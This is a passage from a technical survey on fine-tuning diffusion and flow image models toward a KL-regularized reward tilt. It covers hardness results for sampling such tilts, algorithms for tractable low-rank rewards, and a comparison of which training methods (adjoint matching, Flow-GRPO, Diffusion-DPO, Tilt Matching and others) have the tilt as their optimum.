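Few practical rewards have either form. Average brightness is linear in the pixels, but most large image generators work in a compressed representation, where brightness is not exactly linear. The quadratic form needs the same coefficient c in every direction, and a reward that acts on only one direction can be much harder to sample.

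### A reward that encodes a puzzle

Moitra and colleagues prove hardness with a reduction, showing that a fast sampler would also solve number partitioning, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution. The problem is to decide whether given integers a_1, …, a_d can be split into two groups with equal sums. If x_i = 1 puts a_i in one group and x_i = −1 puts it in the other, such a split exists exactly when some x in {−1,1}^d has ⟨a,x⟩ = 0.

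Let the base be uniform on {−1,1}^d. Its coordinates are independent, so the best denoiser is simple: coordinate i of the average clean sample is tanh(t·x_i/(1−t)²). Anyone can compute the exact scores, and so the base model hides none of the difficulty. Choose the reward so that

λr(x) = −(d+5)⟨a,x⟩².

This is a negative quadratic of rank one, meaning that it depends on x only through one linear combination of the coordinates. A balanced split has reward 0 and therefore weight 1. For any other split, ⟨a,x⟩ is a nonzero integer, so the weight is at most e^(−(d+5)). There are at most 2^d such splits, so their total weight is below 1/100. If a balanced split exists, swapping its two groups gives another, so the balanced splits have total weight at least 2, and their probability under the tilt is at least 2/(2 + 1/100) = 200/201.

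Now suppose that a fast algorithm samples from this tilt with a Wasserstein-2 error of at most 1/4. We can then take one sample, replace each coordinate by its sign, and check whether the resulting split is balanced. A point with at least one wrong sign is at least 1 away from the correct corner, so the sampling error produces a wrong sign with probability at most 1/16. The procedure therefore finds a balanced split with probability above 0.9 if one exists, and the check always fails if none does.

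Number partitioning is NP-hard, so this procedure would imply that NP is contained in BPP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and BPP is the class that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Therefore, if NP is not contained in BPP, no algorithm with running time polynomial in d and C can sample every rank-one negative quadratic tilt to within a Wasserstein-2 error of 1/4.

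The theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time also grows polynomially with the magnitudes of the entries in the quadratic's matrix. Number partitioning is hard only when the integers can be exponentially large in d. With small integers, a table of how many sign choices give each partial sum solves it quickly, and the same table lets us draw exact samples from the tilt. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist for every base distribution, but leave the question open.

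The exponentially large entries are needed only because the reward is quadratic. The proof requires only that each unbalanced split have a weight of at most e^(−(d+5)), so a reward that deducts a fixed amount for every unbalanced split, with λR = d + 5, is just as hard. Rejection sampling takes time exponential in λR, and this example suggests that a general method can't do much better.

The reduction combines two earlier results. Koehler, Lee and Risteski (2022), in *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models*, proved the rank-one hardness for Ising models, which are distributions on {−1,1}^d. Bruna and Han (2024), in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, connected Ising models to diffusion by noticing that the base has an explicit denoiser. On the same base, their method quickly samples the tilt with weight exp(−½xᵀQx) as long as the largest and smallest eigenvalues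 of Q differ by less than 1.

### Hard posteriors with moderate rewards

A second hardness result, which doesn't need enormous entries, concerns posterior sampling, where a user has a noisy measurement y of part of a picture and wants samples from the base distribution conditioned on y. With Gaussian measurement noise of standard deviation β, the reward is r(x) = −‖Ax−y‖²/(2β²) and λ = 1.

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) bases its proof on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but cryptography relies on them. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) describes a simplified version of the construction. Each sample is a pair (s, f(s)) plus a little noise, where s is a random string and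 f is a one-way function. Such samples are easy to generate without a measurement. If a user measures only the second half, a posterior sample has to contain a string s that produces it, so a fast posterior sampler would invert f.

In this version, the scores at medium noise levels might be hard to compute, which would make it a bad example of a pretrained model. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by encoding each bit of f(s) in the position of a fine grid, which is shifted by half a step for one of the bit's two values. Medium and high noise blur the grid away, leaving a distribution with nearly independent coordinates. At low noise, s can be read from the first half of the sample. A neural network of polynomial size can therefore approximate the scores accurately at every relevant noise level.

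Measuring m coordinates, with m between d^0.01 and d/2, then makes posterior sampling take superpolynomial time, even when the distance tolerance and failure rate are both 1/10. The measurement noise β shrinks only like 1/log²d, so the reward's coefficients stay moderate. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, posterior sampling takes time exponential in m, and rejection sampling is close to the best general method.

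Unlike the partition result, this one applies to typical measurements and moderate coefficients. But its reward depends on many directions, and it requires an assumption about one-way functions that is stronger than NP ⊄ BPP.

### Rewards that depend on a few directions

Changing the sign of the quadratic makes low-rank rewards tractable. Let λr(x) = ½‖Bx‖², where B is a matrix with k rows. This reward favours samples that are far out in any of k directions. Moitra and colleagues use the Hubbard–Stratonovich identity,

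exp(½‖Bx‖²) = E_z[exp(⟨Bx,z⟩)], with z drawn from a k-dimensional standard Gaussian.

For a fixed z, the exponential on the right is a linear tilt, so the whole tilt is a mixture of linear tilts. The algorithm lays a grid over the possible values of z and estimates the weight of the linear tilt at each grid point. To estimate a weight, it strengthens the linear tilt in small steps and multiplies the estimated ratios between neighbouring steps. It then picks one z at random according to these weights and uses the lemma to sample from the corresponding linear tilt.

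The grid has k dimensions, so the running time is exponential in k but polynomial in d. The seemingly simpler method of alternating between drawing x given z and z given x can stay in one cluster for a very long time if the base has two distant clusters. The estimated weights give the correct balance between clusters, which the plug-in guidance in the previous section could not do.

The same approach fails for negative quadratics because the corresponding identity has imaginary exponents. Its terms can cancel, so they don't define a mixture that an algorithm could sample from. Positive quadratics are also a problem when their rank is high, since Moitra and colleagues use them to encode MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. Allowing running time polynomial in the size of the entries doesn't help in this case.

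Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, extend the positive result to any reward r(x) = f(Ax) where f is convex and A has k rows. A convex function lies above its tangent planes. The algorithm takes tangent planes of λf at m points spread over the possible values of Ax and combines them into

G(u) = 1 + log Σ_i exp(tangent plane i at u).

The function G is at least λf and exceeds it by at most 1 + log m. Since exp(G) is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, the tilt by G is a mixture of m linear tilts. The algorithm samples from this mixture and keeps each sample with probability exp(λf − G). If the linear tilts are sampled exactly, the kept samples follow the tilt by λf exactly. On average, the algorithm keeps at least one sample in e·m.

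If λf has slope at most ℓ and Ax stays within a radius ρ, the number of planes is at most (1+4ℓρ)^k, where k is the number of directions. With ℓρ = 10, the bound is 41 planes for one direction, 1,681 for two and about 116 million for five. For one direction, this is a large improvement over rejection sampling from the base, which could need up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, draws.

Most familiar rewards, such as agreement with a measurement, have a best value and so are not convex. The second paper calls convexity provably necessary, citing the partition result, but that proof needs exponentially steep rewards, and the convex algorithm is slow on those too. It is not known whether a moderately steep reward with a peak in one direction is always tractable. Tractability also depends on the penalty, because replacing KL with a Wasserstein distance makes concave rewards tractable.

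### What long training can and cannot buy

Training a model and then sampling from it is also an algorithm, so the hardness theorems apply to fine-tuning. But they limit the total time for training and sampling, and a developer can train once and sample millions of times. For a single partition puzzle, a very long training run could find a balanced split and store it in the weights, making sampling easy. For less extreme tilts, a developer could run rejection sampling offline and train a new model on the samples it keeps. At λR = 10, this takes at most about 22,000 base samples for each one kept, which is far too slow for a user waiting for a picture but conceivable for a training set that is generated only once.

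This strategy doesn't work when the model has to handle every possible condition. In the example by Gupta and colleagues, a network that could sample the posterior for any measurement y would be a fast program for inverting f. If f is hard to invert even after unlimited preparation, as cryptographers commonly assume, no amount of training can produce such a network at a practical size.

A diffusion network may also be unable to represent a distribution that is easy to sample by other means. Montanari and Vu (2025), in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, consider matrices of the form uuᵀ, where u is a vector with a few nonzero entries of equal size and random signs. Such a matrix can be sampled almost instantly by drawing u and multiplying, but researchers conjecture that at some noise levels no fast algorithm can denoise it with close to the best possible accuracy. Under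 assumptions of this kind, Montanari and Vu prove that some fast denoisers have almost the lowest training loss that any fast denoiser can reach and yet generate samples far from the target. This happens with every sufficiently smooth denoiser whose loss is near that minimum. A developer who trains on correct samples from a tilt could therefore reach a near-optimal loss and still get the wrong distribution.

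For language models, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a lower bound on running time that depends on coverage, roughly how often the base model produces good responses. In its simplified setting, some problems can be solved efficiently with extra computation at sampling time but not by changing only the training.

These theorems show that hard cases exist, but they don't show that ordinary rewards are among them. Image generators aren't trained on partition puzzles, and Gupta and colleagues note that approximate posterior samplers seem to work fairly well in practice. Xun and colleagues suggest this is because the difficulty may lie only in finding the right region. In their simplified example, a rough estimate within a distance of 1/3 identifies the correct pair (s, f(s)), which leaves only one Gaussian to sample from. They prove that posterior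 sampling is fast when such an estimate is available and the log-density of the base is nearly concave around typical samples. A detailed prompt might help in a similar way, but no theorem covers neural rewards on real image models.

Asking for less accuracy also avoids the hardness. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) gives a fast algorithm with a guarantee based on Fisher divergence, which compares scores. Two distributions can have nearly the same scores wherever samples are common but divide their probability very differently between distant clusters, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the algorithm produces different kinds of picture in the right proportions.

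### Errors in the learned score

The positive results of Moitra and colleagues assume exact scores, but a real network's scores have errors. A small average squared error over noised base samples is enough for sampling from the base. A tilted sampler evaluates the score at other points, where the average squared error can be up to e^(λR) times as large.

The linear-tilt lemma can require evaluating the network even further from the training data, because the shift ((1−t)²/t)λb grows without limit as t approaches 0. With base N(0,1) and λb = 1, the shift at t = 0.1 is 8.1. The sampler then evaluates the network about nine standard deviations from the centre of the noisy data it was trained on, where its output could be almost anything. Both this formula and the one for the running example are exact with the exact score, but the latter is much safer with a learned score because its inputs stay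 on average within about 1.6 standard deviations of the centre.

Xun and colleagues design their sampler so that it never evaluates scores far from the training distribution. They still need a bound on the average fourth power of the score error, which gives more weight to rare large errors than the squared error does. *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that a denoiser with low error on a finite-sample version of the tilt also has low error on the true tilt. This supports training on tilted samples, but a developer must first obtain those samples. Moitra and colleagues call the general effect of score errors on reward alignment "largely an open and subtle question".

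Fine-tuning avoids part of this problem by defining the base distribution as whatever the pretrained sampler produces. The derivation of the path KL works for any drift, so it remains valid when the score is inaccurate, although the starting noise may no longer be exactly independent of the finished sample. The score's errors then become part of the prior, and the tilt can magnify them. If the base model produces a certain kind of broken picture once in 10,000 draws, and an error in the reward model makes λr higher by 5 for that kind of picture than for everything else, an exact tilt produces it about 1.5% of the time.

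## Which fine-tuning methods have the tilt as their optimum

Many training methods optimize for something other than the tilt, so they can miss it even when it is easy to sample. A method has the tilt as its optimum if the model would sample from p* when the network can represent any velocity field and optimization succeeds perfectly. Longer training cannot fix a method that fails this test, although a method that passes may still do badly in practice.

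### Reward alone

Two early methods maximize the expected reward with no penalty. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) treats each denoising step as an action. It scores finished images and makes the random steps that produced high-scoring ones more likely. DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) differentiates through the sampler. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) writes DRaFT's objective as E_ξ[r(ψ(θ,ξ))], where ψ(θ,ξ) is the image that a model with weights θ makes from noise ξ. ReFL is similar to DRaFT but scores the predicted clean image at a randomly chosen step.

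A model that produces only the highest-scoring images maximizes expected reward, so developers rely on stopping training early. The resulting model may not be near any tilt. In the running example (base N(0,1), reward −(x−2)², λ = 1), an idealized DRaFT run moves every sample up the reward gradient. After training time s, the sample that began at x_0 is at 2 + (x_0−2)e^(−2s). When the mean reaches the tilt's mean of 4/3, the variance is 1/9, while the tilt's variance is 1/3.

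DRaFT-K saves memory by differentiating through only the last K steps. Training on these late steps can still change the early steps' base behaviour, because a single network serves all time steps (Beyler and Bach, 2026, *Weighted Adjoint Matching*).

Policy gradients follow a better path in principle. According to *JKO-GRPO* (2026), an idealized policy-gradient update reweights what the old model already produces. If each update multiplied the probability of every finished image by exp(ηr) and renormalized, k updates would give exactly the tilt with reward scale λ = kη, so the scale would depend on when training stopped. Real updates change denoising steps rather than finished images, and they don't change the distribution of the starting noise.

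### A penalty at every denoising step

DPOK, another policy-gradient method, adds a KL penalty at each denoising step. These penalties sum to the path KL, so the stated objective has the tilt as its optimum only if the sampler removes the initial value bias, for example with memoryless noise. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that this penalty gave mediocre results and that training without a penalty was unstable at large scale.

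Flow-GRPO brought the approach to flow models by adding noise to their deterministic sampler. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from language models. For each prompt, the model makes a group of G images, and image i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Every denoising step of the image receives the same advantage. *LaDi-RL* (2026) writes out the objective, which averages

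min(ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A_i) − β·KL(new step ‖ base step)

over images and steps. Here ρ is the new probability of a step divided by its probability under the model that generated the images. A similar method, DanceGRPO, covers both diffusion and flow models.

Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ far from 1 in a single update. It doesn't change the optimum if the data are fresh. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that ρ is then always 1, so the update is an ordinary KL-regularized policy gradient for any ε. With reused data, clipping affects how fast the model learns at each denoising step. Lee and colleagues found that one method of this family heavily clipped the steps near the finished image.

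Advantage normalization changes the optimum. Subtracting the mean is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward scale depend on the model. Leave the sampler aside for a moment and treat the distribution q of finished images as a free choice. A run that has settled at q, where rewards have standard deviation s_q, must satisfy

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/(βs_q)).

This is a tilt with λ = 1/(βs_q). Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change it, so the arbitrary units of an aesthetic score don't matter. But λ now differs between prompts and rises as the samples become more alike.

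The rise in λ can continue without limit. A finite λ has to satisfy λs_q = 1/β, and in the running example λs_q never exceeds 0.92. If β is below about 1.09, no finite λ works, and the model collapses onto the reward's peak despite the KL penalty, because normalization magnifies the remaining differences each time the rewards bunch together. The risk is smaller when the reward depends on many features. With d independent copies of the example, the threshold for β falls to 1.09/√d. For a pass-or-fail reward, unlimited growth in λ moves the model toward the base model conditioned on passing, which may be what the developer wants.

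The KL term causes a separate error. Its gradient at each step includes the penalty for that step's own change but omits the later penalties, which the soft value includes. Lee and colleagues write DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO in one common form based on the reward-only rollouts from the section on value estimates. The signal from these rollouts is too weak at the tilt. In the running example, this form with memoryless noise and no normalization settles at N(1.11, 0.40), while the tilt is N(1.33, 0.33). The missing later penalties account for the entire KL error of 0.09.

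### Learning from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model because, as noted earlier, the difference in reward between two outputs can be computed from their probabilities under the tuned and base models. DPO trains the tuned model so that these differences fit people's choices between outputs. If people prefer x to x' with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(x') − r(x))), a model fitted to enough of these choices is the tilt.

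The probability a diffusion model assigns to a finished image is impractical to compute, so Diffusion-DPO makes two approximations. First, it replaces that probability with the probabilities of denoising steps, and uses Jensen's inequality to move the average over steps and noisy states outside the logistic loss. Second, it gets the noisy states by adding noise to the two images being compared, although the derivation requires states from the tuned model's trajectories. The resulting loss compares how much the tuned network improves on the base network at denoising each image, and is lower when the improvement is greater for the preferred one.

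At the exact tilt with memoryless noise, all trajectories that end at the same image have the same probability ratio, exp(λr(x))/Z, so applying Jensen's inequality to whole trajectories would give equality there. The contributions of single steps still vary, so the practical loss is an upper bound on the loss that DPO would minimize, and its minimum can lie away from the tilt. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, 2025) accordingly classes the practical loss as approximate.

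### Adjoint matching

Adjoint matching by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues passes the test. It combines memoryless noise with a regression that learns the control u, the change to the sampler's drift. For a given control, let

J(x,t) = E[∫_t^1 ½‖u(X_s,s)‖² ds − λr(X_1) | X_t = x]

be the expected remaining cost. The optimal control is −σ_t∇J, with J computed under that same control.

One can estimate ∇J by simulating a trajectory and differentiating its cost with respect to X_t, with the later noise held fixed. The result is the adjoint state a_t. It solves an equation that runs backward from the finished sample:

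da_t/dt = −(∇b)ᵀa_t − (∇u)ᵀ(σ_t a_t + u), with a_1 = −λ∇r(X_1),

where b is the base drift. At the optimum, the average of a_t over trajectories through x is ∇J(x,t), so σ_t a_t + u averages to zero. Adjoint matching leaves that term out. The remaining equation defines the lean adjoint,

dã_t/dt = −(∇b(X_t,t))ᵀã_t, with ã_1 = −λ∇r(X_1).

Each training round simulates trajectories with the current model, solves the lean equation backward along them, and then fits the control by minimizing

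E[½∫_0^1 ‖u(X_t,t) + σ_t ã_t‖² dt].

The gradient step treats the trajectories and the lean adjoints ã_t as fixed data. For a flow model, the step trains the velocity toward v(X_t,t) − ((1−t)/t)ã_t, where v is the base velocity.

To see why the optimal control is the only critical point, write ā(x,t) for the average of ã_t over the current model's trajectories through x. Squared error has its minimum at the conditional average, so a critical point must satisfy u = −σ_t ā. The lean equation, averaged over trajectories with drift b + σ_t u, becomes

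∂_t ā + (b + σ_t u)·∇ā + (σ_t²/2)Δā + (∇b)ᵀā = 0, with ā(x,1) = −λ∇r(x).

Substituting u = −σ_t ā leaves an equation for ā alone. The soft value U_t solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of optimal control,

∂_t U + b·∇U + (σ_t²/2)(ΔU + ‖∇U‖²) = 0, with U(x,1) = λr(x).

Differentiating this in x shows that −∇U satisfies the same equation and final condition as ā. If the solution is unique, ā = −∇U and the control is σ_t∇U, the exact correction. "Critical point" here refers to the control as a function, so a finite network's weights can still get stuck at a different control.

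In the running example, the lean adjoint is 2(X_1−2)·t/(t² + (1−t)²). In the first round, X_1 comes from the base model, and the average target near t = 0 is three times too large, as with the one-sample plug-in estimate. As training moves the samples toward the peak, the reward gradients shrink, and at the tilt the targets are the right size.

Like the policy gradients above, the lean adjoint omits later KL costs, but its optimum is exact because it carries the reward gradient back through the base drift. A tuned sampler partly corrects deviations, so differentiating through it weakens the reward signal, and the later control costs offset that loss. The lean adjoint leaves out both the self-correction and the costs that offset it, so the total signal is still correct.

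The method needs a differentiable reward and backpropagation through the base network along every trajectory. Because the noise is infinite at t = 0, the implementation adds a small offset to the schedule, which makes it only approximately memoryless.

### Do the variants keep the optimum?

Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, avoid the backward pass by changing the reference process. Let N(x) be a Gaussian density. The tilt is also a tilt of that Gaussian, since

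p(x)exp(λr(x)) = N(x)·exp(λr(x) + log p(x) − log N(x)).

With the Gaussian as the reference, the base drift is linear and the lean adjoint is the final gradient times a known function of time. The method generates a finished image in a few deterministic steps, adds noise to get X_t, and trains on the pair. Shin, Shin and colleagues prove that the optimal distribution of trajectories is the same as in adjoint matching, and report convergence up to four times faster.

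The proof covers the ideal objective, but the algorithm differs from it in two ways. First, noising a finished image gives the right distribution of trajectories only at the optimum. The optimal control is therefore a fixed point, but Shin, Shin and colleagues say that convergence to it is not guaranteed. Second, the new final gradient contains the base score ∇log p at the clean image, which they estimate with the base network's score at the noisy state X_t. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased when t is far from 1. In the running example, the estimate at t = 0.1 averages only 12% of the true score. The method therefore has the exact optimum when the clean-image score is perfect, but the practical version can converge to a different solution.

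Weighted adjoint matching is designed to have an optimum other than the tilt. Beyler and Bach multiply the control cost at time t by a weight w(t), usually larger at early times, when the sampler determines an image's coarse features. They prove that this is equivalent to adding KL penalties on the initial parts of the trajectory. With a weight of 1 + w_0 before time τ and 1 afterward, the extra penalty is w_0 times the path KL up to τ.

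A constant weight only rescales λ. For a two-level weight, applying the soft value argument to each period separately shows that the states at time τ have density proportional to p_τ(x)exp(U_τ(x)/(1+w_0)), while the tilt requires the factor exp(U_τ(x)). In the running example with τ = ½ and w_0 = 1, the result is N(1.2, 0.35). As w_0 grows, the result approaches N(1, 0.375), the same as tuning only the second half. The weight therefore reintroduces a milder form of the initial value bias at τ, which the developer chooses.

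### Many small tilts

Tilt Matching, by Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, reaches the tilt without reward gradients. Write v_a for the velocity of a flow model whose samples follow the tilt with reward scale a. They show that

∂v_a(x,t)/∂a = Cov_a(X_1 − X_0, r(X_1) | X_t = x).

Some of the images that a noisy state could still produce have higher rewards than others, and the velocity should turn toward those in proportion to this covariance. A developer can start from the base model at a = 0 and follow the equation up to a = λ.

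At each small step of size h, the explicit version draws samples from the current model, mixes them with fresh noise, and regresses onto v_a + h·r(X_1)(X_1 − X_0 − v_a). Large steps make the velocity inaccurate. In the running example, a sample that starts at x = 0 should have an initial velocity of 4/3. Going from the base to λ = 1 in one explicit step gives 4, while ten steps give 1.52 and a hundred give 1.35, assuming that each step starts from the correct tilt.

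The implicit version removes this error. For any step size, the next velocity v' is the only solution of

E_a[exp(hr(X_1))(v'(x,t) − (X_1 − X_0)) | X_t = x] = 0.

Solving for v' gives the average of X_1 − X_0 with each pair weighted by exp(hr), which is the flow matching velocity for the reweighted data. The training target is v_a + (exp(hr) − 1)(X_1 − X_0 − v'), and each gradient step treats this v' as fixed. The average gradient is a positive multiple of the current error in v', so the average descent step points toward the solution.

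Both versions pair finished samples with independent noise, so they have no initial value bias. Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo prove that the result is the deterministic counterpart of the optimal memoryless sampler, which is also the target of adjoint matching. Weighting the ordinary flow matching loss by exp(hr) gives the same optimum, but the gradients are at least as noisy when h is small. In every version, each round trains on the previous model's samples, so errors from incomplete regression carry over from one tilt to the next.

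Iterative tilting, which Pachebat and colleagues developed independently, does nearly the same thing for scores. It divides the tilt into N updates, each of which adds to the score λ/N times the conditional covariance between the reward and the score of the noising process. Each update has an error of order 1/N², so the total error should shrink roughly like 1/N if the regressions are accurate. The tilt is the method's limit as N grows, but not its exact optimum at a fixed N.

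### Balancing whole trajectories

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models that build objects step by step with probabilities proportional to a given weight. Their training losses apply to diffusion because a denoising trajectory also builds an object step by step. The trajectory-balance loss for fine-tuning is the squared residual

(log Z + log Q(path|x_0) − log P(path|x_0) − λr(x_1))²,

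where Q is the tuned model, P the base, and Z a learned constant. If the residual is zero on every trajectory, Q is the base reweighted by exp(λr)/Z, and its samples follow the tilt. The loss needs only reward values.

However, Q must be a probability distribution for each starting point, so the residual can vanish everywhere only if every starting point has the same expected exponentiated reward. This holds with memoryless noise or a single fixed start. For other samplers, if the trajectories come from the current model and the gradient doesn't pass through the sampling, the average gradient equals that of the path KL objective, because a constant such as log Z doesn't change the average. The method then ends at the optimum with the initial value bias. *FlowRL* (2025) uses the corresponding equivalence between trajectory balance and KL divergence to train language models, which have no starting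 noise to cause this problem. Because the residual includes the log ratio of the whole trajectory, the loss also includes the later penalties that Flow-GRPO's update leaves out.

A related method, Residual ∇-DB, imposes a balance condition on the gradients of single steps. It approximates the value gradient with the reward gradient at a predicted clean image and trains a small network to correct the difference. A perfect correction network would make the estimate unbiased, but Lee and colleagues found that these networks contribute almost nothing in existing methods, so the bias from using the predicted image remains.

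### Selecting samples and retraining

Another exact method is to run rejection sampling on the base model, as in the previous section, and train on the accepted samples with the ordinary pretraining loss. Anil and colleagues emphasize that this imposes the endpoint KL penalty without computing it. As in Tilt Matching, the training pairs use fresh noise, so the starting noise causes no bias.

Most developers instead keep a fixed share of the samples, which wastes fewer of them. Anil and colleagues show that this also produces a tilt, but with a reshaped reward. If F(r) is the fraction of base samples with a reward below r, keeping the best of M samples multiplies the density by M·F(r(x))^(M−1). With M = 4, a picture of median reward becomes half as likely, and the very best become four times as likely. The KL divergence from the base model is log M − (M−1)/M for every continuous reward, or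 about 0.64 when M = 4. The tilt depends only on how the pictures rank by reward, not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

These results apply to one round of fine-tuning that starts from the base model. If a developer repeats exponential reweighting on the tuned model's own samples, λ grows with every round. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the eventual collapse onto the highest reward and a remedy that adds a Wasserstein penalty. With that penalty, the optimum is generally not the KL tilt.

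Anil and colleagues also propose P-GRAFT, which stops partway. It scores finished images but trains on the noisy states they came from, and the tuned model runs only from pure noise to an intermediate time τ. The base model does the rest. Even if the selection uses exact exponential weights, the finished samples have density

p(x)·E[exp(U_τ(X_τ)) | X_1 = x] / Z,

where the expectation is over the noisy states that lead to x. This blurs the reward, because an image gains probability if its noisy ancestors also lead to other good images. In the running example with τ = ½ and memoryless noise, the result is N(0.67, 0.83), far from the tilt.

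The argument for P-GRAFT is statistical. Scores at high noise are simpler and easier to learn, but noisy states predict the reward less well. Anil and colleagues measured this with a molecule generator and a reward of 1 for stable molecules. Knowing the state halfway through denoising, instead of only the initial noise, reduced the unexplained variance of the reward by about 2%. Three quarters of the way through, the reduction was 37%. The choice of τ therefore matters a great deal, and for this reward a τ early in denoising gives little basis for selection.

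### Two attempts at a common theory

Lee and colleagues use the name reward score matching for the form these methods share. Its regression target is the base score plus γ_t times an estimate of the value gradient ∇U_t, where γ_t can vary over time. The loss can also include a term that pulls the model's score toward the previous model's. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the value gradient and how strongly they apply it at each time. DRaFT and ReFL fit this form with the KL penalty set to zero. Diffusion-DPO doesn't fit, and DiffusionNFT doesn't fit exactly because it relies on a form of reward-weighted regression.

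To have the tilt as its optimum, a method of this form must have γ_t = 1 at every time, and its estimate must average to ∇U_t when the model has reached the tilt. The pull toward the previous model doesn't change the optimum because it vanishes once training settles, and a positive weight on the whole loss at each time affects only the speed of training. Adjoint matching satisfies both conditions. Flow-GRPO has γ_t = 1, but its reward-only rollouts give too weak an estimate of ∇U_t.

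Many methods use γ_t to downweight steps where their estimate is unreliable. SQDF, the soft Q-function method from the section on value estimates, discounts the noisy steps, and TempFlow-GRPO reduces the signal near the finished image. Lee and colleagues treat such weighting as secondary to the estimator. That may be right for training speed, but γ_t also changes the optimum. Their redesign for differentiable rewards uses the reward gradient at the finished image without backpropagating it through the sampler. It raises rewards faster than the methods it replaces, but it also isn't an exact estimate of ∇U_t.

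*A Unified Perspective on Fine-Tuning and Sampling with Diffusion and Flow Models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) compares methods that target the tilt. It splits each loss into a bias term, which measures the distance between the learned and optimal drifts, and a variance term, which adds noise to the gradients without changing their average. With the paper's weighting of errors across time, the bias term for score matching equals the path KL from the optimal process to the learned one.

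With this weighting, adjoint matching has finite variance if the base density is strongly log-concave, meaning at least as sharply peaked as some Gaussian. Ordinary score matching, the usual pretraining loss applied to tilted samples, has infinite variance because its targets grow without bound at both ends of the trajectory. Target score matching, which trains on the clean tilted score ∇log p + λ∇r, also has infinite variance, but only because of the noisy end. Novel score matching, which combines these two methods, has finite variance. Developers can still use ordinary or target score matching with other weights, but the losses then no longer measure the path KL.

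Real image distributions have many separate modes and are not log-concave. Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo argue that trajectories spend most of their time in regions where log-concavity holds locally, which is plausible but unproven. In the log-concave case, they also show that the lean adjoint is at most t/(t² + (1−t)²) times as long as the final reward gradient, for a straight-line flow whose base is at least as concentrated as a standard Gaussian. This factor never exceeds 1.21 and falls to zero at the noisy end, which helps explain why the backward equation stays stable.

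They also identify a gap in the guarantees for score matching. Its losses assume samples from the tilt, which aren't available at the start, so some algorithms use samples from the current model, which are meant to improve during training. No theorem guarantees that this converges to the tilt. With the ordinary loss it need not, because training a model on its own unweighted samples should leave it unchanged.

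### The methods compared

The entries in the table hold if the base model is perfect, the network is unrestricted and optimization succeeds. "Path KL optimum" means the tilt if the noise is memoryless, and otherwise the distribution with the initial value bias.

| Method | Regularizer | Starting noise | Optimum | Reward gradient needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | None | Fixed Gaussian | Highest-reward images only | No |
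| DRaFT, ReFL | None, apart from early stopping | Fixed Gaussian | Highest-reward images only | Yes |
| DPOK | KL at each step | Fixed Gaussian | Path KL optimum as stated; weaker with reward-only rollouts | No |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | KL at each step, clipping | Fixed Gaussian | Not the tilt; λ depends on the prompt and the model | No |
| Diffusion-DPO | Comparison with the base model's denoising | Noise added to the image pairs | Approximate | No, uses preference pairs |
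| Adjoint matching | Path KL | Memoryless | Tilt | Yes |
| Efficient adjoint matching | Path KL from a Gaussian reference | Memoryless | Tilt, given the exact clean-image score | Yes |
| Weighted adjoint matching | Path KL weighted by time | Memoryless | Tilt only if the weight is constant | Yes |
| Tilt Matching, implicit | Chosen final λ | Independent of the samples | Tilt | No |
| Iterative tilting | Chosen final λ | Independent of the samples | Tilt in the limit of many steps | No |
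| Trajectory balance | Log ratio of whole trajectories | Fixed Gaussian or single start | Path KL optimum; tilt from a single start | No |
| Exact rejection sampling | Endpoint KL, through selection | Independent of the samples | Tilt | No |
| Best of M, then retraining | Endpoint KL, through selection | Independent of the samples | Tilt of a reward based on rank | No |
| P-GRAFT | KL at an intermediate time | Independent of the noisy states | Tilt of the noisy states, not of the images | No |

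## Experiments in which the correct tilt is known

The optima in the table above assume an unrestricted network and perfect optimization. To find out what training actually produces, researchers choose problems whose tilt they can calculate or sample exactly, and compare the trained model with that tilt. Reward scores can't replace this comparison because a wrong distribution can have a higher expected reward than the tilt, as one-sample plug-in guidance does in the running example.

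In a small problem, a developer can also use a network that easily represents the tilt and train it until it stops changing. Any remaining error is then a bias of the method. Such tests are much weaker evidence about a large image model, because its training stops early and its network may be unable to represent the tilt, and the resulting errors could be larger than the bias.

### Constant and memoryless noise in one dimension

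Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a one-dimensional flow model with the path KL penalty and plotted its samples against the tilt. The samples matched the tilt with the memoryless schedule but not with constant noise, as the theory of the initial value bias predicts.

The plots confirm that the bias exists, but its size depends on the problem. In the running example, a constant noise level of 1 gives N(1.23, 0.34) instead of N(1.33, 0.33), a KL error of 0.02. It would take about 270 samples for the shift in the mean to reach three standard errors. In an image model, a shift this small would be hard to see.

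### Two clusters and a linear reward

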